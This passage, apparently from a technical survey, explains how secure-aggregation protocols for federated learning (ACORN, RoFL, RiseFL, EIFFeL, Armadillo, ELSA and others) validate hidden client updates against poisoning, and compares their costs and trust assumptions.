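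### From one entry to a million

Commitments made from hashes do not help here, because the server has to check arithmetic on the committed values. These systems use Pedersen commitments instead. They rely on a mathematical group in which raising an element to a power is easy, while working out the power afterwards is infeasible. To commit to an entry $x$, the user picks a random $r$ and sends

$$C(x,r) = g^x h^r$$

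where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of the group. The random $r$ hides $x$. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, because the exponents add up, so the server can do sums on numbers that it cannot read. Each commitment takes 32 bytes.

The user must then show that $x$ lies in the allowed range. The usual method writes $x$ in binary and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. A 16-bit entry has 16 digits to check, so an update with a million such entries has 16 million. RoFL (Lycklama and colleagues, 2023) commits to each entry separately and proves that each is in range, so both the computation and the upload grow with the size of the model. For 262,000 entries, they reported an upload of 51 MB, 48 times the size of the unprotected update.

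Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, extended the sparse 2020 protocol, in which each user shares masks with only a few neighbours, and shrank the upload by using a single commitment for the whole update. With a separate public element for each position, the commitment is

$$C = h^r g_1^{x_1} g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_\ell^{x_\ell}$$

and it still takes 32 bytes. They also avoid binary digits. An entry $x$ lies between 0 and $t-1$ exactly when $x(t-1-x)$ is not negative, and in that case $4x(t-1-x)+1$ is always a sum of three squares. Take $t=16$, which allows the values 0 to 15. For $x=5$ the expression is $4\cdot5\cdot10+1=201$, and $201=14^2+2^2+1^2$. For $x=20$ it is $4\cdot20\cdot(-5)+1=-399$, and no squares add up to a negative number. The user commits to the three square roots for every entry and proves that the equations hold.

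This leaves a loophole because exponents wrap around at a very large number $q$, as the earlier examples wrapped around at 100, and after wrapping, $-399$ can be a sum of squares. The user must therefore also show that none of the numbers is large enough to wrap. A rough check is enough, because $q$ exceeds $2^{250}$ and honest entries have about 16 bits. The user adds up the numbers with random coefficients and proves that the totals are small. This proof would almost certainly fail if any number were huge.

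All these claims combine into one equation about two long vectors. The user proves it with Bulletproofs, a 2018 proof system, by repeatedly folding the vectors to half their length and sending two group elements each time. For $n$ numbers the proof takes $2\log_2 n+4$ elements, and Bell and colleagues put $n$ at about eight times the number of entries. A million entries therefore need about 50 elements, or 1.6 KB, while one commitment per entry would take more than 33 MB.

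The proof would be useless if a user could commit to a harmless update and then mask a different one. Each user therefore also commits to their total mask and proves that the masked vector combines the two committed ones. The masks must also cancel across users, but having each user prove that they generated theirs correctly would be very slow. Instead, the server multiplies all the mask commitments together. The product should be a commitment to the total mask that the server recovers during unmasking, and the users jointly prove that it is, without any extra rounds. A failed joint proof shows that somebody cheated but not who. ACORN-detect, the version that Bell and colleagues timed, then stops without a result.

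ACORN-detect assumes that users may cheat in any way. It also keeps updates private from a cheating server, under the same conditions as the 2020 protocol.

### Cheap to send, slow to compute

With 1,000 users and 262,144 entries per update, each raw update is 705 KB. Secure aggregation without checks increases this to 1,030 KB, while ACORN-detect needs 1,032 KB and RoFL more than 51 MB. Bell and colleagues put the extra communication of ACORN-detect at roughly 0.1 times that of secure aggregation without checks, and it is much less for large models.

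Proving a bound on an update takes far longer than masking it. On one thread of a laptop processor, an ACORN-detect user needed 76 seconds to mask 262,144 entries of 16 bits and prove an L-infinity bound on them, and 296 seconds for a million entries. Masking a million entries without a check took 1.06 seconds, so defending against malicious users made this part of the user's work take about 280 times as long. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was three times slower than the laptop, so a million entries would take it about 15 minutes.

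A short proof still depends on every entry of the update. By the cost formula of Bell and colleagues, the user performs about 48 exponentiations per entry, or 12.6 million for 262,144 entries, to produce a proof of a few dozen group elements. RoFL has larger uploads but is not faster. In *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed RoFL and ACORN on the same machine with 100,000 parameters. A user needed 502 seconds for RoFL and 261 for ACORN.

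Bell and colleagues also measured whole training runs on a laptop without a graphics processor. Their baseline is secure aggregation without checks, and the times include each user's own training.

| Task | Parameters | Time per iteration, no check | With L2 check | Increase in time | Increase in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 6.7 s | 5.5 times | 1.05 times |
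| Small photographs, small network | 62,000 | 0.9 s | 18.8 s | 21 times | 1.02 times |
| Small photographs, larger network | 273,000 | 20.9 s | 100 s | 4.8 times | 1.01 times |
| Text by Shakespeare | 818,000 | 285 s | 520 s | 1.8 times | 1.01 times |

The factors range from 1.8 to 21 mainly because training time differs so much across the four tasks. The check itself adds about 0.29 milliseconds per parameter in every row. If this rate held for a network of 10 million parameters, the check would take each user about 48 minutes per iteration on the laptop, regardless of training time. The added traffic is roughly 2 KB per iteration in all four tasks.

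The server has to verify the proofs. This took 131 seconds for 500 users with 262,144 entries each, and the laptop ran out of memory with twice as many entries. Servers can divide the proofs among many machines, so the users' time is the harder limit.

Faster masking does not necessarily make the checked protocol faster. Bell and colleagues also designed lattice-based masks, which cut the time to mask a million entries from 1.06 seconds to 0.13. But these masks contain small random errors, and the user must also prove that the errors are small. For 65,536 entries, the proofs took 26 seconds with the lattice masks and 19 seconds with the ordinary ones.

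### Shortcuts for the prover

An earlier system called zPROBE checks only a random sample of the entries, which is quicker. Bell and colleagues object that one enormous entry can ruin a model, and a sample will probably miss it.

Zhu and colleagues sample directions instead of entries in their system, RiseFL. Once a user has committed to an update $u$, the server draws $k$ public vectors $a_1,\dots,a_k$ of normally distributed random numbers. The user multiplies each of them with $u$ entry by entry, adds up the products to get $\langle a_i,u\rangle$, and proves that

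$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle a_i,u\rangle^2 \le B^2\gamma$$

Every entry of $u$ affects every one of these totals, so an enormous entry can't go unnoticed. The sum divided by the squared length of $u$ follows a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, so the odds of passing can be calculated. Zhu and colleagues choose $\gamma$ so that an honest user fails with probability only $2^{-128}$. With $k=1{,}000$, as in their tests, $\gamma$ is about 1,700, although the sum for an update exactly at the limit averages only $1{,}000\,B^2$. This margin also helps cheaters. An update 20% over the limit would nearly always pass, one 40% over would pass about once in a thousand attempts, and one 50% over would pass less than once in 100 million.

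In return, the user needs range proofs for about a thousand totals, however many parameters the model has. Zhu and colleagues measured the following for 100 users, up to 10 of whom may cheat.

| Parameters | RoFL | ACORN | RiseFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47 s, 3.7 MB | 25 s, 0.03 MB | 2.3 s, 0.7 MB |
| 100,000 | 502 s, 37 MB | 261 s, 0.3 MB | 9.3 s, 3.5 MB |
| 1,000,000 | out of memory | out of memory | 79 s, 31 MB |

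RiseFL sends more than ACORN because it goes back to making one commitment per entry. At the phone upload speed of 1 MB per second, the million-parameter update would take 31 seconds to send, which is less time than the proof takes to compute. With 10,000 parameters, local training took 7.6 seconds, and with the cryptography the user's work takes 1.3 times as long as in trusted training.

RiseFL's 28-fold speed advantage over ACORN at 100,000 parameters is less certain. Bell and colleagues measured 0.29 milliseconds per parameter for ACORN on their own, newer machine. At that rate, ACORN would take 29 seconds instead of 261, and RiseFL would be about three times as fast. RiseFL assumes that fewer than half of the users cheat and that the server may cheat to learn someone's update. But Zhu and colleagues trust the server to run the checks properly, because it benefits from a sound model.

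*LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) reports a much larger gain from replacing exponentiations with lattice-based proofs. A user needed 0.02 seconds to prove an L-infinity bound in a photograph-recognition task, compared with 78.7 seconds for ACORN and 94 for RoFL. Verification took 0.006 seconds instead of about 30. The paper's ACORN figure is close to the 76 seconds that Bell and colleagues measured for the larger photograph network, so the baseline looks fair. LZKSA builds on the sparse 2020 protocol and is designed to resist quantum computers. It targets cheating users, and its proofs also cover their use of the masking keys. If other teams reproduce these timings, the check would take less time than ordinary masking.

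*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) checks updates without zero-knowledge proofs. Each user adds a single mask, which must be small compared with the update, and the servers measure the length of the masked vector directly. In most respects, the check adds little overhead. With 2,048 users and 10,000 parameters, it raised a server's time per iteration from 75 to 78 milliseconds and left the users' time at about 22 milliseconds.

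Small masks hide updates less well than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues suggest masks of up to 20% of the largest entry in the previous overall update. If that entry was 0.05, servers that see a masked value of 0.043 can infer that the true value lies between 0.033 and 0.053. With an ordinary mask, they would learn nothing. To judge whether small masks hide enough, Liu and colleagues rely on experiments with attacks that reconstruct training data. Larger masks hide more but disturb the measurement. In a clothing-recognition task with 10% of the users attacking, the filter was reliable only with masks below the suggested 20% maximum. Aion also spreads trust over several servers, eight in many of the tests, and requires that fewer than a third of them cheat. Almost all the users may cheat, even in collusion with the cheating servers.

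*WhiteCloak*, presented by Lu, Cui and Lu in February 2026, adds a way to blacklist anonymous users to ACORN. Without it, users who get a new anonymous credential in every iteration can come back after their update fails the check. WhiteCloak users also prove, without revealing who they are, that they are registered and not on the blacklist. In the Shakespeare task, this added 1.8 seconds and 36 KB per user, or 0.34% of ACORN's time and about 0.1% of its traffic. The added time hardly depends on the size of the model. The server must be honest-but-curious, because a malicious one could blacklist honest users.

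### Checks on more than length

An update can be short and still point in a harmful direction. One alternative is to compare its direction with that of a reference update, which the server computes on a small dataset it trusts. FLTrust gives each update a weight equal to the cosine of the angle between the update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. An update that points the same way as the reference gets a weight of 1, and one at right angles to it gets 0.

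*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets users compute these weights themselves and prove that they did so correctly. The proof is 803 bytes long, and one server can check it in less than a second, whatever the size of the model. Encryption makes the system slow. With 304,000 parameters, a user took 76 seconds to encrypt the update and 8.4 seconds to prove the weight, and the upload was 128 MB. The proof is surprisingly quick, since it also has to cover the encryption. Fan and colleagues describe ByzSFL as about 100 times faster than existing solutions, but the measured factor is 85, and the baseline is their own design based on fully homomorphic encryption. With 19,000 parameters, an iteration took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 for that design. RoFL, which checks only norms, took 122 to 131 seconds.

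Users may cheat in ByzSFL, but its two servers must not collude, because one holds the encrypted updates and the other holds the key. The server with the updates must also reject invalid proofs, so a cheating user who colludes with it can bypass the check. The goal in *PRoVeFL* is harder, because only one server is assumed to be honest.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) checks whether an update improves the model on other people's data. Users split their updates and some of their training examples into shares for a few computing servers. The servers use MPC to measure how much each user's model improves accuracy on examples from several other users. For each user, they discard the highest and lowest scores and average the rest, then leave out the users with the lowest averages. They also apply a norm bound set from the median length of the hidden updates, and nobody sees the scores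 or the bound.

Checking a hidden update takes a lot of computation because the servers have to run whole neural networks on hidden numbers. If $c$ users may cheat, each update needs $2c+1$ checkers so that most of them are honest. With 100 users, 10 of whom may cheat, that is 21 checkers per update and 2,100 tests per iteration, each on several examples. SLVR can work with honest-but-curious or malicious servers, provided a majority are honest. Choi and colleagues benchmarked only an honest-but-curious version with three servers, so their timings leave out the extra time needed to protect against a malicious server.

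### What a norm bound stops

In 2019 Sun and colleagues tested norm bounds against attackers who scale up an update to plant a backdoor, using handwriting from many real people, and concluded that the bounds were an effective defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues later studied attacks that aim to make a model worse in general. They found that a norm bound is enough to protect federated learning in real deployments, and questioned the need for more elaborate and resource-intensive defences. In experiments with RoFL, norm bounds narrowed attackers' options considerably, but backdoors for rare inputs, such as the stop sign with a sticker, survived. Zhu and colleagues note that newer defences deal with such backdoors by combining norm bounds with smoothing of the model's parameters.

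Attackers who coordinate can do a lot of damage within the limit. Suppose 1,000 users each send an update of length 1, and 100 of them are attackers. If the 900 honest updates point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and their contribution to the average has a length of about 0.03. The attackers' updates all point in the same direction, so their contribution has a length of 0.1. Real honest updates agree more than this, but the agreement usually weakens as a model nears its best accuracy.

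Choi and colleagues tested this kind of attack with 10 malicious users out of 100. The simple attackers added noise, flipped the sign of their updates or trained on wrong labels. The adaptive attackers knew the defence and searched for the most damaging updates that it would let through. The table gives the models' accuracy after 500 iterations, with the norm bound set from the median length. The first column of results is for the most damaging of the three simple attacks.

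| Images | Norm bound, simple attacks | Norm bound, adaptive attack | SLVR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.0% | 88.3% | 97.4% |
| Clothing | 86.7% | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| House numbers | 91.5% | 19.8% | 83.6% |
| Small photographs | 77.8% | 21.8% | 73.3% |

On the two harder tasks, the adaptive attack left the model protected by a norm bound close to useless, with accuracy not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The results do not refute Shejwalkar and colleagues, because the share of attackers matters. An attacker would need a million phones to control 10% of ten million, but only one hospital to control 10% of ten. For a service with very many users, a norm bound stops the single user with the thousandfold update, and RiseFL or LZKSA can enforce it in seconds or less for models of about 100,000 parameters. For a small consortium, a norm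 bound alone leaves a serious gap in protection, however efficient the proof.

Even attackers who simply scale up their updates can stay under the limit if they scale them moderately. Liu and colleagues tested ACORN's norm check against attackers who multiplied their updates by various factors. On clothing images, the check became less effective when the factor was below 7.5, because the updates no longer exceeded the limit. Aion's filter blocked the attacks at every factor from 1.25 to 12.5. But those attackers did not adapt to the filter, so the test is little evidence of how well it would block attackers who did.

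Norm bounds can also exclude honest users. Choi and colleagues began training with 100 users who had images of handwritten digits and later added users with photographs of house numbers. The newcomers' updates had much larger norms, and a limit set from the original data rejected all of them. A limit based on the median norm had the same problem, because the newcomers' updates tended to lie above the median. A looser limit would admit the newcomers, but it would also let every attacker send larger updates.

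## What does it cost to finish a round when some users sabotage it?

A norm-bound proof lets the server detect a user who submits an oversized update, but in ACORN-detect and RoFL the server then stops without a result. Suppose a service samples 1,000 phones per iteration, and an attacker controls 1% of the phones it samples from. The chance that a sample contains no saboteur is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. With 0.1% of the phones, the attacker can block 63% of the iterations. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes such sabotage as a denial-of-service attack that leaves the server unable to train the model.

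Banning the culprit is not always possible, because a failed joint proof about the masks in ACORN-detect does not identify anyone. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that honest users can also cause a failure. If a phone loses its connection after sending its masked update but before answering the server's last question about the masks, the server lacks a piece of the joint proof and has to abort. The paper's fix adds a round to ACORN-detect.

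To finish an iteration despite sabotage, the server must find and remove the bad contributions and still recover the sum of the rest. Cheating users can then influence the result only by choosing their own update within the permitted range. Ma et al. call this disruption resistance.

### Every user checks every other user

In EIFFeL, users check each other's updates. Each user splits their update, entry by entry, into Shamir shares for all the others, and adds shares of a proof that the update is valid. The others run the check on their shares and send the server short answers, which are shares of the verdict. The server combines these to get the verdict, and neither it nor the other users see the update. The check can be any public rule made of additions and multiplications, so it isn't limited to norm bounds.

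Some of the checkers may lie, to get an honest update rejected or a bad one accepted. Error correction deals with them. Suppose the secret is 20 and the shares lie on the line $20+7x$, which gives four checkers 27, 34, 41 and 48. The third checker reports 90 instead of 41. The other three points still lie on one line, and no line through the false point passes through more than one of them, so the server can discard it and read off 20. With only three checkers and one liar, every pair of points would define a different line, and the server could not tell which was right. In general, if $t$ of $n$ shares are enough to recover the secret, the server can correct $q$ false shares and make up for $e$ missing ones as long as

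$$2q + e < n - t + 1$$

Roy Chowdhury et al. set $t$ to one more than the number $m$ of cheating users, so that they cannot pool their shares to read someone's update. With $t=m+1$ and $q=m$, the condition becomes $3m+e<n$. So fewer than a third of the users may cheat, and every dropout lowers that limit.

EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per iteration to train a digit recogniser with 100 users, 10% of whom sent poisoned updates, and the model was as accurate as one trained without poisoning. But each entry of an update comes with check values, which recipients use to verify that their shares are consistent, and the number of check values per entry grows with $m$, the number of malicious users the system must tolerate. Each user receives these values for every entry from every other user, so if $m$ is a fixed fraction of the $n$ users, the work and traffic per user grow as $n^2$ times the length of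 the update.

Bell and colleagues give a communication figure of 94 MB per user for 100 users and updates of 10,000 entries, about 3,000 times the 31 KB of the raw update. Transferring 94 MB at 1 MB per second would take about a minute and a half. For 1,000 users and 262,144 entries, they extrapolate to 240 GB, which would take almost three days at the same speed.

EIFFeL protects the privacy of updates even from a malicious server that colludes with the cheating users, but it relies on an honest server to compute the sum correctly. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that whoever runs the server wants a good model and so has no reason to let bad updates through.

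### Removing cheaters in stages

ACORN-robust, which Bell and colleagues present alongside ACORN-detect, keeps the pairwise masks of ordinary secure aggregation. Two neighbours must send the server identical commitments to the mask they share. If one is honest, a mismatch exposes the other. Two dishonest neighbours can cover for each other, so users must commit to their random values before they learn who their neighbours are.

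When the server excludes a user for cheating, the masks of that user's neighbours no longer cancel. The server has to ask other users for the missing pieces, and some may send false ones, so it has to exclude them and ask again. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of users and depends partly on chance. For 1,000 users, Ma and colleagues calculate that the protocol finishes within 9 rounds with 90% probability if 1% of the users cheat, and within 13 if 10% cheat.

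The table shows Bell and colleagues' figures for traffic per user when the server is honest-but-curious, some users are malicious, and the cheating rate equals the dropout rate.

| Users and entries | Cheats, dropouts | Raw update | ACORN-detect (aborts) | ACORN-robust | EIFFeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users, 10,000 entries | 5% each | 31 KB | 47 KB | 365 KB | 94 MB |
| 1,000 users, 262,144 entries | 5% each | 705 KB | 1,032 KB | 1,350 KB | 240 GB (extrapolated) |
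| 1,000 users, 262,144 entries | 33% each | 705 KB | 1,064 KB | 14 MB | not possible |

Removing cheating users instead of aborting the round adds 31% to the traffic for long updates when few users cheat. When a third of the users cheat and another third drop out, it multiplies the traffic by 13.

These savings over EIFFeL depend on an honest-but-curious server. To remove a cheating user's contribution, the server recovers all the masks that hid it, which also lets it read that user's update. A malicious server could falsely accuse an honest user and read their update the same way. Ma's team suggest making the server attach evidence to each accusation, which would require more communication. Bell and colleagues thought an extension to malicious servers was possible but left it for later, and they did not benchmark ACORN-robust.

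### Long updates, short keys

Armadillo reuses Flamingo's idea of a committee. As in Willow, users send encrypted updates to the server, and the committee helps the server recover only the sum of the short keys.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the numbers 2, 4 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. Everyone knows the public number 37. Each user picks a secret key and a small random error, and sends

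$$37 \times \text{key} + \text{error} + 100 \times \text{value}$$

Ana has key 11 and error 3, and sends $407+3+200=610$. Ben has key 25 and error −2, and sends 1,323, which is 323 modulo 1,000. Chloe has key 8 and error 1, and sends 397. The server adds the three messages and gets 330 modulo 1,000. If it obtains the sum of the keys, 44, it can subtract $37\times44=1{,}628$, which leaves 702 modulo 1,000. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 700, which represents 7, the sum of the users' values 2, 4 and 1.

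The errors make it infeasible to work out the keys from the messages. A real key of 256 numbers can hide thousands of entries because each entry has its own row of public numbers to combine with the key. This is the outer layer of the protocol.

In the inner layer, each user splits their key among a committee of randomly chosen users, 512 in most of the tests. One polynomial hides all 256 numbers of the key, so each committee member receives a single share from each user. Each member adds up these shares and sends the server one number, and the server uses the members' numbers to reconstruct the sum of the keys. A user who disappears before sending anything is not part of the sum, and no one has to repair any masks.

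A saboteur can attack this in several places. For example, if Chloe used an error of 61 instead of 1, the server would get 762 and round it to 8. Every user therefore proves in zero knowledge that their encryption is correct, their error is small, their update respects the norm bounds, and their shares belong to the key they committed to. The server checks these proofs and drops users whose proofs fail.

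The server cannot read the encrypted shares, though, so Chloe could send a valid share to one committee member and a bad one to another. Only the first member would include her in the total, making the two members' totals inconsistent. To prevent this, a member who receives a bad share complains to the server, revealing the share and proving that Chloe's message decrypts to it. If the share doesn't match Chloe's commitment, the server tells the whole committee to leave her out. A dishonest member cannot produce a valid proof for a false complaint.

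Finally, committee members can lie about their totals, and the server corrects these errors the same way as in EIFFeL. In the tested configuration, the server needs 332 of the 512 shares to recover the secret, so it succeeds as long as twice the number of lying members plus the number of missing ones is below 181. With 26 liars and 26 dropouts, roughly 5% each, this sum is 78.

The protocol takes three rounds of communication. Everyone sends a message in the first, the committee sends complaints in the second, and it sends its totals in the third. Ordinary users can leave after the first.

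### What a round costs

Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma's team counted the operations its users would perform and timed them in the same programming language as their own system. They then simulated both protocols with 1,000 users, realistic network delays and a total dropout allowance of 10%.

The server in such a protocol waits for a fixed time and treats anyone who is late as a dropout. If the protocol tolerates 10% dropouts overall, it can lose 3.3% of the users in each round if it has three rounds, but only 1.1% if it has nine. With nine rounds, the server must therefore wait longer for the slowest phones in each round.

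| | Rounds | Dropouts allowed per round | Wait per round | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armadillo | 3 | 3.3% | 12 s | 36 s |
| ACORN-robust, 1% cheats | 9 | 1.1% | 22.5 s | 203 s |
| ACORN-robust, 10% cheats | 13 | 0.8% | 25.5 s | 332 s |

In the second row, ACORN-robust has three times as many rounds, and each lasts almost twice as long, so the total wait is 5.6 times as long. If its server waited only 12 seconds per round, too many users would be late and the aggregation would fail.

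Computation matters much less than waiting. On one thread of an Apple M4 processor, an Armadillo user needed about 1.1 seconds for an update of roughly 1,000 entries and 15 seconds for roughly 16,000. Armadillo is slower than ACORN-robust, whose listed steps add up to about 9 seconds, because proving that the errors are small and the shares correct takes 7 of the 15 seconds. For phones, six more seconds of computation is a good trade for avoiding more than two and a half minutes of waiting.

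Ma and colleagues report that a round takes 37 to 55 seconds from start to finish with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Armadillo is 3.9 to 8.9 times as fast, and its advantage is smallest when updates are long and few users cheat. The times for ACORN-robust are lower bounds because they exclude its server's computation, which includes about 40 seconds for checking commitments. Both systems finish despite malicious users and assume an honest-but-curious server. The simulations did not include trusted training, so these results don't show the overhead over it.

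The factor also reflects slow phones and a server that always waits a fixed time. Hospitals with fixed connections might answer within a fraction of a second, so nine rounds would take a few seconds at most. Armadillo's users would then wait less but compute more, and the better system would depend on how quickly the ACORN-robust server could check its commitments.

Armadillo's timings leave out a slowdown that sabotage can cause. The server checks all the proofs in one batch, which takes about 3 milliseconds per user for the shorter updates and 15 for the longer ones, using eight threads. If the batch fails, the program checks the proofs one by one. The timings come from copies of a single valid submission, so they never include this slower check. Complaints add little time, since the server can check each in less than 0.14 milliseconds.

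An Armadillo user uploads 166 KB for an update of roughly 1,000 entries and 660 KB for one of roughly 16,000. Of these, 98 KB are encrypted shares for the committee, about 42 KB are commitments and proofs, and the rest is the encrypted update, at 32 bytes per entry. The entries in the tests are whole numbers between −6 and 6, each of which would fit into four bits, so the larger upload is about 80 times the size of the raw update. Sending it takes less than a second at 1 MB per second. A committee member downloads 224 bytes for each user and needed 0.08 seconds of computation for 1,000 users.

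Armadillo is meant for small models, and its tests stop at about 16,000 entries. For the network with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained on simulated phones, 32 bytes per entry would be 53 MB. If proof time kept growing in proportion to the number of entries, each user would need about 25 minutes per iteration. Faster norm proofs would help Armadillo more than they would help ACORN-robust, because Armadillo relies on them more heavily and waits less.

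Committee members keep their decryption keys from one iteration to the next, so a key that leaks later would expose the shares in old messages. The committee can also be hard to assemble. With 10% dropouts, Ma and colleagues recommend 512 members if 1% of users cheat, 560 if 5% do and 832 if 10% do. A consortium of ten hospitals is too small to form such a committee, unlike a service with millions of phones.

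### Why the server may only be curious

Armadillo counts as secure only against malicious users and committee members. The privacy proof in the current version assumes that the server follows the protocol, though the server may combine what it sees with what cheating users see.

One reason is that a malicious server could exploit the complaints. It could pass on an honest user's encrypted share with a false commitment. The committee member would find that the two do not match, complain, and reveal the share. If the server did this with enough members, it could rebuild the user's key and read the update.

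Another reason is that cryptographers usually prove a server learns only the sum by constructing a simulator that is given only the sum and can still produce fake messages that look real to the server. The simulator has to send fake masked updates before a malicious server chooses whose updates to count, and that choice determines the sum the fakes must add up to. In most proofs, the masks come from a hash function that the simulator controls, and the simulator changes the function's outputs afterwards so that the fakes match that sum.

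Input validation blocks that step because users must also commit to their masks, and the simulator can't change a mask after committing to it. A commitment with a secret trapdoor would get around this by letting the simulator open it to a different value.

Ma and colleagues conclude that RoFL and ACORN-detect lack a formal proof for their claims to protect privacy against a malicious server. Bell and colleagues say they prove this for ACORN-detect, with an argument that closely follows the one for the 2020 protocol and adds the zero-knowledge property of the new proofs. The two groups disagree over whether that addition is enough when the commitments fix the masks in advance. Neither describes an attack on ACORN-detect, and Ma and colleagues stress that the conflict does not rule out maliciously secure protocols with input validation. But the malicious-server guarantee for ACORN-detect is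 less settled than the one for aggregation without input validation.

Like Willow, Armadillo has no pairwise masks, so it needs another defence against a server that sends different models to different users. Ma and colleagues suggest that users send a hash of the model to the committee, which would exclude everyone whose hash differs from the majority's.

### Two servers instead of one

Much of this difficulty disappears if two servers run by separate organisations share the work. In *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023), each user splits their update between the two servers, which check its length and add it to the total without seeing it. A user sends one message and can then leave. The servers discard updates that fail the check, so a few malicious users cannot stop them from producing a result.

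Each user sends the servers shares of the binary digits of each entry in their update, so the number of digits limits the entry's size. With three digits, no entry can exceed 7. The servers turn these into shares of ordinary numbers and use triples to add up the squares of the entries. Each user supplies the random material for checking their own update, so the servers don't have to make the triples. The servers test it before using it, since a cheating user might supply bad material.

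ELSA's main saving comes from how it catches a malicious server. General-purpose protocols for this step send more than ten times as much data as their honest-but-curious versions. In ELSA, the user also gives the servers the random numbers they will use on the update, so the user can compute in advance every message the two servers should exchange about it. The user sends a digest of those messages, and the honest server compares it with what it receives. Knowing these messages gives the user no advantage, since they concern only that user's own update.

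Rathee and colleagues found that protecting against a malicious server adds 7% to 25% to the running time and almost no communication, compared with the same system with an honest-but-curious server. Users may be malicious in both cases. Rathee and colleagues also report total running times 146 to 305 times shorter than RoFL's and 6 to 8 times shorter than those of Prio, an earlier two-server system. RoFL uses a different trust model, so part of the gain over it comes from assuming that the two servers do not collude.

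ELSA guarantees a correct result despite malicious users, but against a malicious server it protects only privacy. A malicious server can still make the result wrong by adding an arbitrary amount to its share of the total or letting oversized updates through. It can also exclude honest users. If it excluded all but one honest user and the remaining users were colluding with it, the sum would reveal that user's update. To prevent this, the honest server stops the iteration if fewer than a minimum number of updates remain.

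This protection depends on the two servers being independent. Ma and colleagues object that this is hard to ensure when one organisation owns both, and *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* also argues that non-colluding aggregators may be unrealistic in most applications. Rathee and colleagues point to working examples, including the systems that collect Firefox usage statistics and COVID-19 exposure notifications. In ELSA, however, the application's developer sets up the two servers, so the company that users want protection from also chooses the server meant to keep it in check.

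Removing the central server avoids this choice. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes a protocol that withstands malicious users and malicious aggregators and filters out harmful updates. One version needed about 46 seconds of processor time per iteration for aggregation with 1,000 participants and 100,000 parameters. That figure excludes the time participants spend waiting for one another, which made up most of the total in the Armadillo simulations.

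## What does it cost to train on secret data when most servers are honest?

The protocols so far hide only users' updates. In outsourced training, a few servers run gradient descent entirely on secret shares of the data and the model. If most of the servers are honest, training with the better systems takes 1.1 to 4 times as long with protection against a cheating server as without it. Hiding the data in the first place slows training far more than adding this protection does.

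### Why activation functions are slow

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds up the products. An activation function then changes each sum. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Additions of shared numbers need no messages, but multiplications do. If server 1 holds $x_1$ and $y_1$, and server 2 holds $x_2$ and $y_2$, the product is

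$$(x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2) = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2$$

Each server can compute one of these terms alone, but $x_1y_2$ and $x_2y_1$ combine numbers from different servers. To compute them, the servers use up a triple and exchange messages.

ReLU is harder because the servers must determine whether a hidden number is negative. In arithmetic modulo 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 can represent −50 to −1. The shares 41 and 62 add up to 3, while 41 and 22 add up to 63, which represents −37, so a server that holds only 41 can't tell whether the hidden number is negative. The sign depends on the carries from adding the shares digit by digit. Each carry depends on the one before, so the servers need a chain of small hidden multiplications and several rounds of communication.

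Early systems used garbled circuits for this step. One server encrypts a logic circuit gate by gate, and the other evaluates it without learning what the values mean. *SecureNN* (Wagh, Gupta and Chandran, 2019) puts the resulting increase in communication at a factor of 128.

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) was the first system to train neural networks on shares held by two honest-but-curious servers. It trained a three-layer network with about 118,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 60,000 images and 15 passes over the data. The best-known training time, 21,000 seconds, or just under six hours, relies on two shortcuts. The data owners prepared the triples, which is safe only if no data owner colludes with a server, and the servers squared numbers instead of applying ReLU. Without these shortcuts, training would take an estimated 294,000 seconds, or 3.4 days. Nearly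 all of that is time spent making the triples, which Mohassel and Zhang extrapolated.

Their online phase, which runs once the triples are ready, took 4,240 seconds with ReLU and 653 with squaring, so ReLU accounted for most of the online time. Over a wide-area network, each of the 7,000 iterations would have needed about 2,200 seconds of preprocessing and 30 seconds online, or about half a year in total.

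### Two shares out of three

A third server makes all of this much faster. ABY3 (Mohassel and Rindal, 2018) and several later systems use replicated secret sharing, in which each server holds two of the three shares of each number.

Suppose the servers want to multiply 3 by 5 modulo 100. The shares of 3 are 41, 27 and 35, and the shares of 5 are 62, 18 and 25. Server 1 holds the first and second share of each number, server 2 the second and third, and server 3 the third and first. The full product has nine terms, such as $41\times62$ and $41\times18$, and every term involves two shares that some server holds together. Each server adds up three of them:

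- Server 1 computes $41\cdot62 + 27\cdot62 + 41\cdot18 = 4{,}954$, which is 54.
- Server 2 computes $27\cdot18 + 35\cdot18 + 27\cdot25 = 1{,}791$, which is 91.
- Server 3 computes $35\cdot25 + 41\cdot25 + 35\cdot62 = 4{,}070$, which is 70.

These add up to 215, which is 15 modulo 100. To get back to two shares each, every server must send its result to one neighbour, but an unmasked result could reveal something about the shares used to compute it. The servers therefore first add random numbers that sum to zero modulo 100, here 12, 55 and 33, which they generate from common seeds without exchanging messages. The new shares are 66, 46 and 3. Server 2 sends 46 to server 1, server 3 sends 3 to server 2, and server 1 sends 66 to server 3. The multiplication required each server to send only one number and used no triple.

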